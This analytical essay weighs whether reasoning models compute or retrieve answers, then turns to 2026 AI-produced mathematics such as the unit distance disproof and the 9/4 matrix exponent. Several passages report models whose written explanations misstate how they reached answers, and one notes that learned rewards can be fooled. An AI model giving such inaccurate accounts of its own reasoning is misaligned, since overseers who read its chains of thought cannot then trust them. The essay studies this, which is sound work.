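In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on some combinations of string operations. The models could then solve other combinations that were absent from training, which shouldn't happen if reinforcement learning only made familiar solutions more likely. When the researchers left an operation out of reinforcement learning, adding isolated examples of it didn't repair the gap, but adding combinations that used it did.

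Other studies also suggest that models learn to combine skills by practicing combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but seldom helped with problems that required combining two of them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69%, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers also solved larger puzzles, including ones whose solutions had a structure they hadn't seen in training.

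In an apparent exception, Wang and colleagues' models improved at chains after practicing only single steps. The chains apply the same operation repeatedly, passing each result to the next step, so the models had little to learn about combining steps. In the other studies, the model has to select both the operation and the source of its input.

These results fit what Raventós and colleagues found in small networks, where the variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of examples of each. The frequency of the tested combinations does not easily explain the results, because training excluded those combinations.

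### Approximate retrieval

Unlike most of the studies above, Subbarao Kambhampati does not treat the chain of thought as a literal record of how a model reaches its answer. In Quanta Magazine, he says that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The model has absorbed a huge number of worked solutions, and writing text related to the problem makes the next piece of a similar solution more likely, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. On this account, the text can help the model even if it doesn't describe a calculation.

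In its strongest form, this account explains why models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where checkers let developers add many verified solutions to the training data. It also explains why a model that can follow a procedure for a while eventually fails, as models did in Apple's puzzles. Kambhampati thinks models mostly haven't learned the underlying algorithm and that newer ones have only pushed the point of failure further out. He also argues that, given how models are trained, describing a solution step by step before giving it would be harder for them than guessing the solution.

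The content of a chain of thought sometimes has little effect on a model's answer. Kambhampati's group trained models on incorrect or irrelevant chains and found no loss of accuracy on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the right answer. A 2024 study from New York University found that rows of dots worked in place of a readable chain. A 2025 study of open reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their written steps had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

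Developers usually train reasoning models in a way that does little to make every step matter. A program that checks only the final answer gives a sound argument and an unsound one the same reward if both reach the correct answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its written reasoning short, and whether another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure that the reasoning was causally important or verifiable.

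### Does a misleading report mean that nothing was computed?

A model's explanation of a computation it performed can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, its explanation described the method taught in school, which was not the method it had used.

The experiment with dots may even be evidence against retrieval, because dots contain nothing about the problem that could help a model retrieve a similar solution. If dots help, the most likely reason is that each extra token lets the network do more computation, as with the filler numbers in Greenblatt's tests. This is evidence that the written words aren't always the reasoning, but not that the model is recalling an answer.

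Steps with no effect on the answer are also ambiguous. If someone checks a sum and finds no mistake, removing the check wouldn't change the result, but the check was still a calculation. A model may also solve a problem in two ways, so that removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

The content of the chain mattered a great deal in other tests. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open reasoning models write chains for multiple-choice questions. They then replaced the chain with different text and made the models answer immediately.

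| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no chain |
|---|---|
| The model's own chain | +18 to +33 points |
| The same tokens in random order | 0 to +11 points |
| A chain from another question | −18 to +3 points |
| Random tokens | −4 to +4 points |

If related words only helped the model recall the answer, the shuffled chain should have kept most of the benefit. However, a complete chain often states the answer, so some of the gain may come from copying it. Bachmann and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving weaker models only the beginning of a stronger model's chain. As little as 20% of the chain helped the weaker models solve problems they had never solved before. A good hint would help a model whether it computes or retrieves its answers, so this result doesn't show which it does.

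These findings are compatible with Kambhampati's, because his group changed the chains that models learned from, while Ballon and colleagues changed the chains of models that had finished training. A model can learn to do one task without a meaningful chain and still rely on a meaningful chain for another task.

Sometimes a model clearly gets the right answer because it writes out the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues' network guessed when it answered immediately but was right when it wrote out all 50 steps. There are about 10^15 possible input strings of that length, so it can't have been recalling their answers. Reasoning also helped GPT-5 make legal moves on chessboards with scattered pieces. But written reasoning can still be biased toward common text, as o1's was on ciphers.

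A defender of approximate retrieval can reply that the model retrieved a method and applied it to new material. That may well be true, but a method that works equally well on new material is general computation, wherever the model got it. The disagreement is testable only if approximate retrieval predicts that accuracy will fall as problems become less like the solutions in training, even when the problems need the same number of steps.

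### Bubeck and Mitchell

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He thinks "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that people can see this by reading its chain of thought.

The first part of this reply is reasonable, because puzzle scores have risen steeply since Apple's tests. The second part is weaker, because readers can't tell from a chain whether it caused the answer. The chain Bubeck referred to, for a 2026 mathematical proof, was also a summary that two people had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains, so outsiders can't repeat tests like Ballon and colleagues' on the strongest models, and Kambhampati's evidence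 from small and open models may not apply to them.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that training models to write chains of thought improves their results, but says that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. For her, the practical question is whether people can trust the model's answers. How the model found an answer may not matter if a checker can verify every one, but without a checker, a model that is right for the wrong reasons on familiar problems may fail on unfamiliar ones without anyone noticing.

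### Rare tasks with a checker and common tasks without one

Most tasks on which models have improved quickly are both common in human text and easy to check, so success on them fits every account. The accounts differ more on tasks that are rare in human text but easy to check, such as solving a newly invented puzzle, and on common tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a persuasive letter.

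| Account | Rare task with a cheap checker | Common task without one |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in human text decides | Models stay bad at it | Models are good at it |
| Reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities | Models become reliable if the base model sometimes succeeds | Models stay about as good as pretraining made them |
| Reinforcement learning builds new abilities | Models can become good if the base model knows the parts | Models improve more slowly than on the rare task |
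| Approximate retrieval | Models do well on puzzles close to those they practiced | Models do well where the text offers close examples |

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested part of this. They varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems set in a second kind of story, then used reinforcement learning with an automatic checker on problems from both settings. When problems from the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models didn't learn to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data included only two-operation problems in that setting.

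Reinforcement learning therefore seems to need relevant examples to appear in the pretraining data with some minimum frequency, but their frequency doesn't seem to limit how much the model can then learn. The minimum may be different for large models. The models tested had only 100 million parameters, and 1% of their 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million tokens. Nobody knows whether a large model needs a similar share of its data, a similar number of examples, or much less of either.

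*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning that uses a rule-based checker with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. Training with the checker improved reasoning, but it improved conversation much less than the reward model did. Training with the reward model on open-ended conversation, which has no such checker, also brought large gains in reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning can therefore work on tasks without a rule-based checker, although a learned score is easier to fool than a set of tests.

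Neither study varied both how common a task was in pretraining and whether it had a checker, and no one seems to have published an experiment that does. Researchers could take one family of tasks, make some common in pretraining and others rare, and give half of each group a checker during reinforcement learning. They would need to match the tasks for difficulty and score them all with the same hidden checker at the end. If the rare tasks with a checker overtook the common ones without one, how often a task appears in human text would be a poor guide to what models can do. To test approximate retrieval as well, the researchers could add new tasks that need the same number of steps but look less and less like the ones in training.

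## New results in mathematics and science

Open problems in mathematics are the hardest test of the idea that models look up their answers, because nobody has written down the solutions. A correct answer alone would be weak evidence, since many open problems ask whether a conjecture is true, and a blind guess would be right about half the time. But a model can't guess a proof, which may run to hundreds of pages and can fail at any step.

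Language models produced many such proofs in 2026. People guided the models closely on some proofs and hardly at all on others, which affects how much each proof reveals about the model.

### From a single prompt to months of collaboration

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, who had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for every ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved that some arrangements reach n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In their version, ε is only about 6 × 10^-38, but any fixed number above zero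 refutes the conjecture. They report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI model.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with results on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

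People did little during most of these proofs, but they chose the problems and wrote the prompts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that a prompt can contain a useful hint, and that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much more collaborative. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a predicted value. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page letter and a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement. The Lean community has verified the proof.

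*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the corresponding case of the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the argument uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

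Gary Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that Alpöge did not simply type in a request to solve the problem. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found the proof alone, but the letter supports Marcus's account of how much guidance Claude had. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided than the unit distance proof is.

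### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find one entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices, we multiply a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and add up the results. This takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

In 1969, Volker Strassen set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications and instead found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). We can treat a four-by-four matrix as a two-by-two matrix of blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 instead of 64. Each time the matrix size n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8. Since 7 is about 2^2.81, the number of operations grows as n^2.81.

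The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method for multiplying n × n matrices can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, in which case multiplying huge matrices would take hardly longer than writing them down.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Growth in cost when n doubles |
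|---|---|---|
| 3 | The ordinary method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Decades of refinements | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | The answer many researchers expected | 4 times |

OpenAI's faster method relies on polynomials, which are quick to multiply. The product of two polynomials with ten coefficients each has 19 coefficients, and we can recover them from the product's values at 19 points. We get each value by multiplying the two polynomials' values at that point, so this takes 19 multiplications instead of the 100 needed to multiply every pair of coefficients.

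Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalized a step in OpenAI's proof that gets several products for the price of fewer. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by four others, P₁ to P₄, each in the variable z. Instead of four multiplications we do three, A(P₁ − zP₂), A(P₂ − zP₃) and A(P₃ − zP₄), and combine them:

A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + z²A(P₃ − zP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄

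The middle terms cancel. If the polynomials are short enough, AP₁ and z³AP₄ don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁. Subtracting it from the first product gives AP₂, and so on. In general, c multiplications give c + 1 products.

This saves nothing yet, because each polynomial we multiply is now one coefficient longer. But when c is large, there is a gap of zeros between the two remaining terms, and part of another product fits into the gap. We multiply the extra polynomial by a tiny quantity, so that it doesn't disturb the other answers, and divide by that quantity at the end. Now c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them only in part. By repeating the step in many variables and exchanging the roles of the inputs and the output, Pass gets a method for matrices with any exponent above

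(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The exponent is 2.367 with c = 10, which beats the earlier record, and 2.261 with c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4. The method is useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous.

OpenAI's proof used a theory that Strassen published in 1988 to establish the exponent without constructing an algorithm. It covered only the complex numbers. Two papers extended the result to every number system in which division works: *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026).

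On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the strategy in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster algorithm existed, it could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough shrinking would take the network below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no faster algorithm can exist.

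The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Earlier lower bounds were fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and no such bound can rule out an exponent of 2. The new bound grows faster than n² and exceeds 2.5n² when n is above 625. OpenAI also proved in Lean that the exponent is 9/4. Two separate checking programs accepted that proof in an independent audit, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

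### Proving what few people expected

If models are biased toward common text, they should have favored an exponent of 2, because decades of papers and lectures had named it as the likely answer and had not singled out 9/4. This case resembles the ciphers with unlikely answers, except that here the model gave the unfamiliar answer. The unit distance result also went against expectation, since Alon and colleagues say that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture.

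In both cases, any pull toward the familiar answer was too weak to decide the outcome. This is consistent with the Bayes argument, because a proof is extremely strong evidence. A model without a proof lacks that evidence to outweigh its preference for the familiar answer. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%. The proof appeared around the same time. Human forecasters had also been far too cautious. One week earlier, their typical estimate was 2035. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the idea that models rely on received opinion when they can't work out the answer.

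By late November, 9/4 was already a natural candidate for the true exponent. OpenAI had posted the faster method on October 2, and three weeks later Amanov and colleagues showed that its techniques could not give a lower exponent. If the model had seen this work, or if its prompt named the target, it would have been less biased toward exponents more common in its training text, but it still had to find a proof that no earlier text contained.

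Search with a checker could also produce an unexpected answer. Suppose one program writes arguments at random and a second throws out the invalid ones. Whatever remains is true, even if nobody expected it. If the first program were strongly biased toward 2, it would waste most of its attempts on proofs that can't work, but the proof that remained would show no sign of the bias.

Blind search can't be the whole explanation, however, because a proof with only 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each would have 10^100 candidates. In these systems, the model makes the good steps likely. Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that many AI systems owe part of their success to ordinary software that guides and checks the model, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses Lean. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the suggestion that Lean had helped find the unit distance proof.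 Other researchers translated the proof into Lean afterward, in *Beyond the Library* (2026).

A fairer test of whether familiar answers pull models off course would use many open problems on which experts had a clear expectation. Researchers would match the problems for difficulty and compare how often a model solves them when the experts turn out to be right and when they turn out to be wrong. If the pull exists, the model should succeed less often when the experts are wrong. Researchers would need records of failed attempts as well as successes, including the failed proofs, which would show what the model had been trying to prove.

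### Answers that someone already had

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called it a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that contained the answers.

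This was literal retrieval, which was useful to Bloom but was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems. Mistaking retrieval for a new solution is less likely with the 2026 results that drew the most attention. Experts had worked on the unit distance problem for decades. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, traced the ideas in the new proof to earlier papers but still treated the theorem as new. An overlooked source is more likely for an obscure problem that only a few people have studied, and some of the 372 may be of that kind.

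The source can also be unpublished, which makes it harder to find. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, which the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported this in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

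Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, Claude can't have recalled the finding from the Copenhagen conversations. The two teams could also have found the same enzyme system independently, since it exists in nature. Mestre's suggestion about guidance is compatible with Anthropic's statement, and it matters more for judging the model, because a person who tells the agents where to look has done part of the discovery. The agents' instructions and a full record of the search would help settle how large that part was. So would repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the conversations.

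### Does a proof only recombine known techniques?

A defender of the frequency explanation can accept that the theorems are new and still argue that the models only recombined techniques from their training text. Alon and colleagues partly agree about the unit distance proof, writing that it relies on ideas one can attribute, "at least in retrospect", to several earlier papers.

The points of Erdős's square grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi with whole a and b. In such a number system, adding a number of length 1 moves a point by exactly one unit. If many such steps are available, and each keeps most of a set's points inside the set, then the set contains many unit distances. Earlier mathematicians had counted the numbers of length 1 within a single number system. The new idea was to use an infinite sequence of ever larger systems, in which the number of steps grows fast enough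 to exceed the conjectured limit. The tools for building these systems and finding the steps were already in the literature.

The model's argument depended on the behavior of several prime numbers at once, although one is enough, and a stronger published theorem would have made the construction easier. This is a small sign that the model was assembling an argument rather than copying one.

Human proofs recombine known techniques too. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an argument Stepanov used for a related problem, and the pre-2026 records for matrix multiplication came from decades of refining a single method. In the strictest sense, every proof in Lean is a recombination, because it applies the same rules of logic to a few standard axioms. Nobody has a good measure of how far a proof is from earlier work, and without one, the claim that language models recombine known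 techniques doesn't distinguish them from human mathematicians.

Leech and colleagues attach informal notes on originality to some of the October results, including the first proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are spread, has no zeros in a strip of fixed width. Their note on this proof begins with "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The manuscript proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined such a result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. So a proof whose methods look unoriginal can still establish something experts thought was out of reach.

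The length of a computer-checked proof depends heavily on who writes the code, which limits its use as an objective measure of how much someone has to add to the existing library. The unit distance proof in *Beyond the Library* has 14,831 lines of Lean, while another team's version has about 33,000, even though both assume the same two earlier theorems.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes judging a paper by its human contribution, defined as what remains after subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce. This could help award credit to people, but it can't measure the novelty of an AI's own proof, and a paper's result would change whenever the tools improved.

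Amanov and colleagues come closest to a real measure, though for a different purpose. They listed five ingredients of the faster method for matrices and four rules for combining them, and proved that no combination gives an exponent below 9/4. Researchers could run the same analysis on the techniques mathematicians had before the autumn of 2026. If no combination of those reached 9/4, OpenAI's proof would contain something that recombination under those rules can't supply. Some of the proof's ingredients are classical, such as the efficient way to multiply polynomials, while the step that Pass generalized comes from the proof itself. But a critic can always break a new ingredient into smaller known parts, so the answer depends on which parts and rules the researchers allow at the start.

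Even if a new result uses only known techniques, how often those techniques appear in training text doesn't explain how a model finds the right combination. Most combinations of techniques can't have appeared in any training text, as with the combinations of language skills in Skill-Mix. A model that chooses techniques that work together, adapts each one to the others and checks that they fit is doing most of what people mean by mathematical research.

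### Successes from thousands of attempts

Results from a large batch of problems indicate reliability better than a famous success does, because the number of attempts is known. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

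One proof is enough to show that the model has an ability, even if it failed on the other 3,999 problems. But a mathematician with a new problem wants to know how likely the model is to solve it, and a collection of successes isn't enough to estimate that. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Such a rate depends on the list of problems as much as on the model, so neither this rate nor the one for the 4,000 problems would carry over to problems chosen in a different way.

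Selection is more misleading when nobody can check the results. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 200, and writes a convincing but flawed proof for only 2% of the rest. Then 76 of its 276 apparent solutions are wrong, which is more than a quarter. Checking the proofs by computer removes nearly all of these, as long as the statement checked is the one mathematicians care about. About 42% of the 372 results had a complete proof in Lean when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no such proof, according to Maier. Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

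A low success rate also doesn't imply that the model was retrieving answers, since a small risk of error at each step adds up over a long proof, as it does in the Tower of Hanoi. The frequency explanation specifically predicts that failures will cluster in areas of mathematics with little published work, even among problems of similar difficulty. Researchers could look for that pattern in the list of 4,000 problems, using the result of each attempt.
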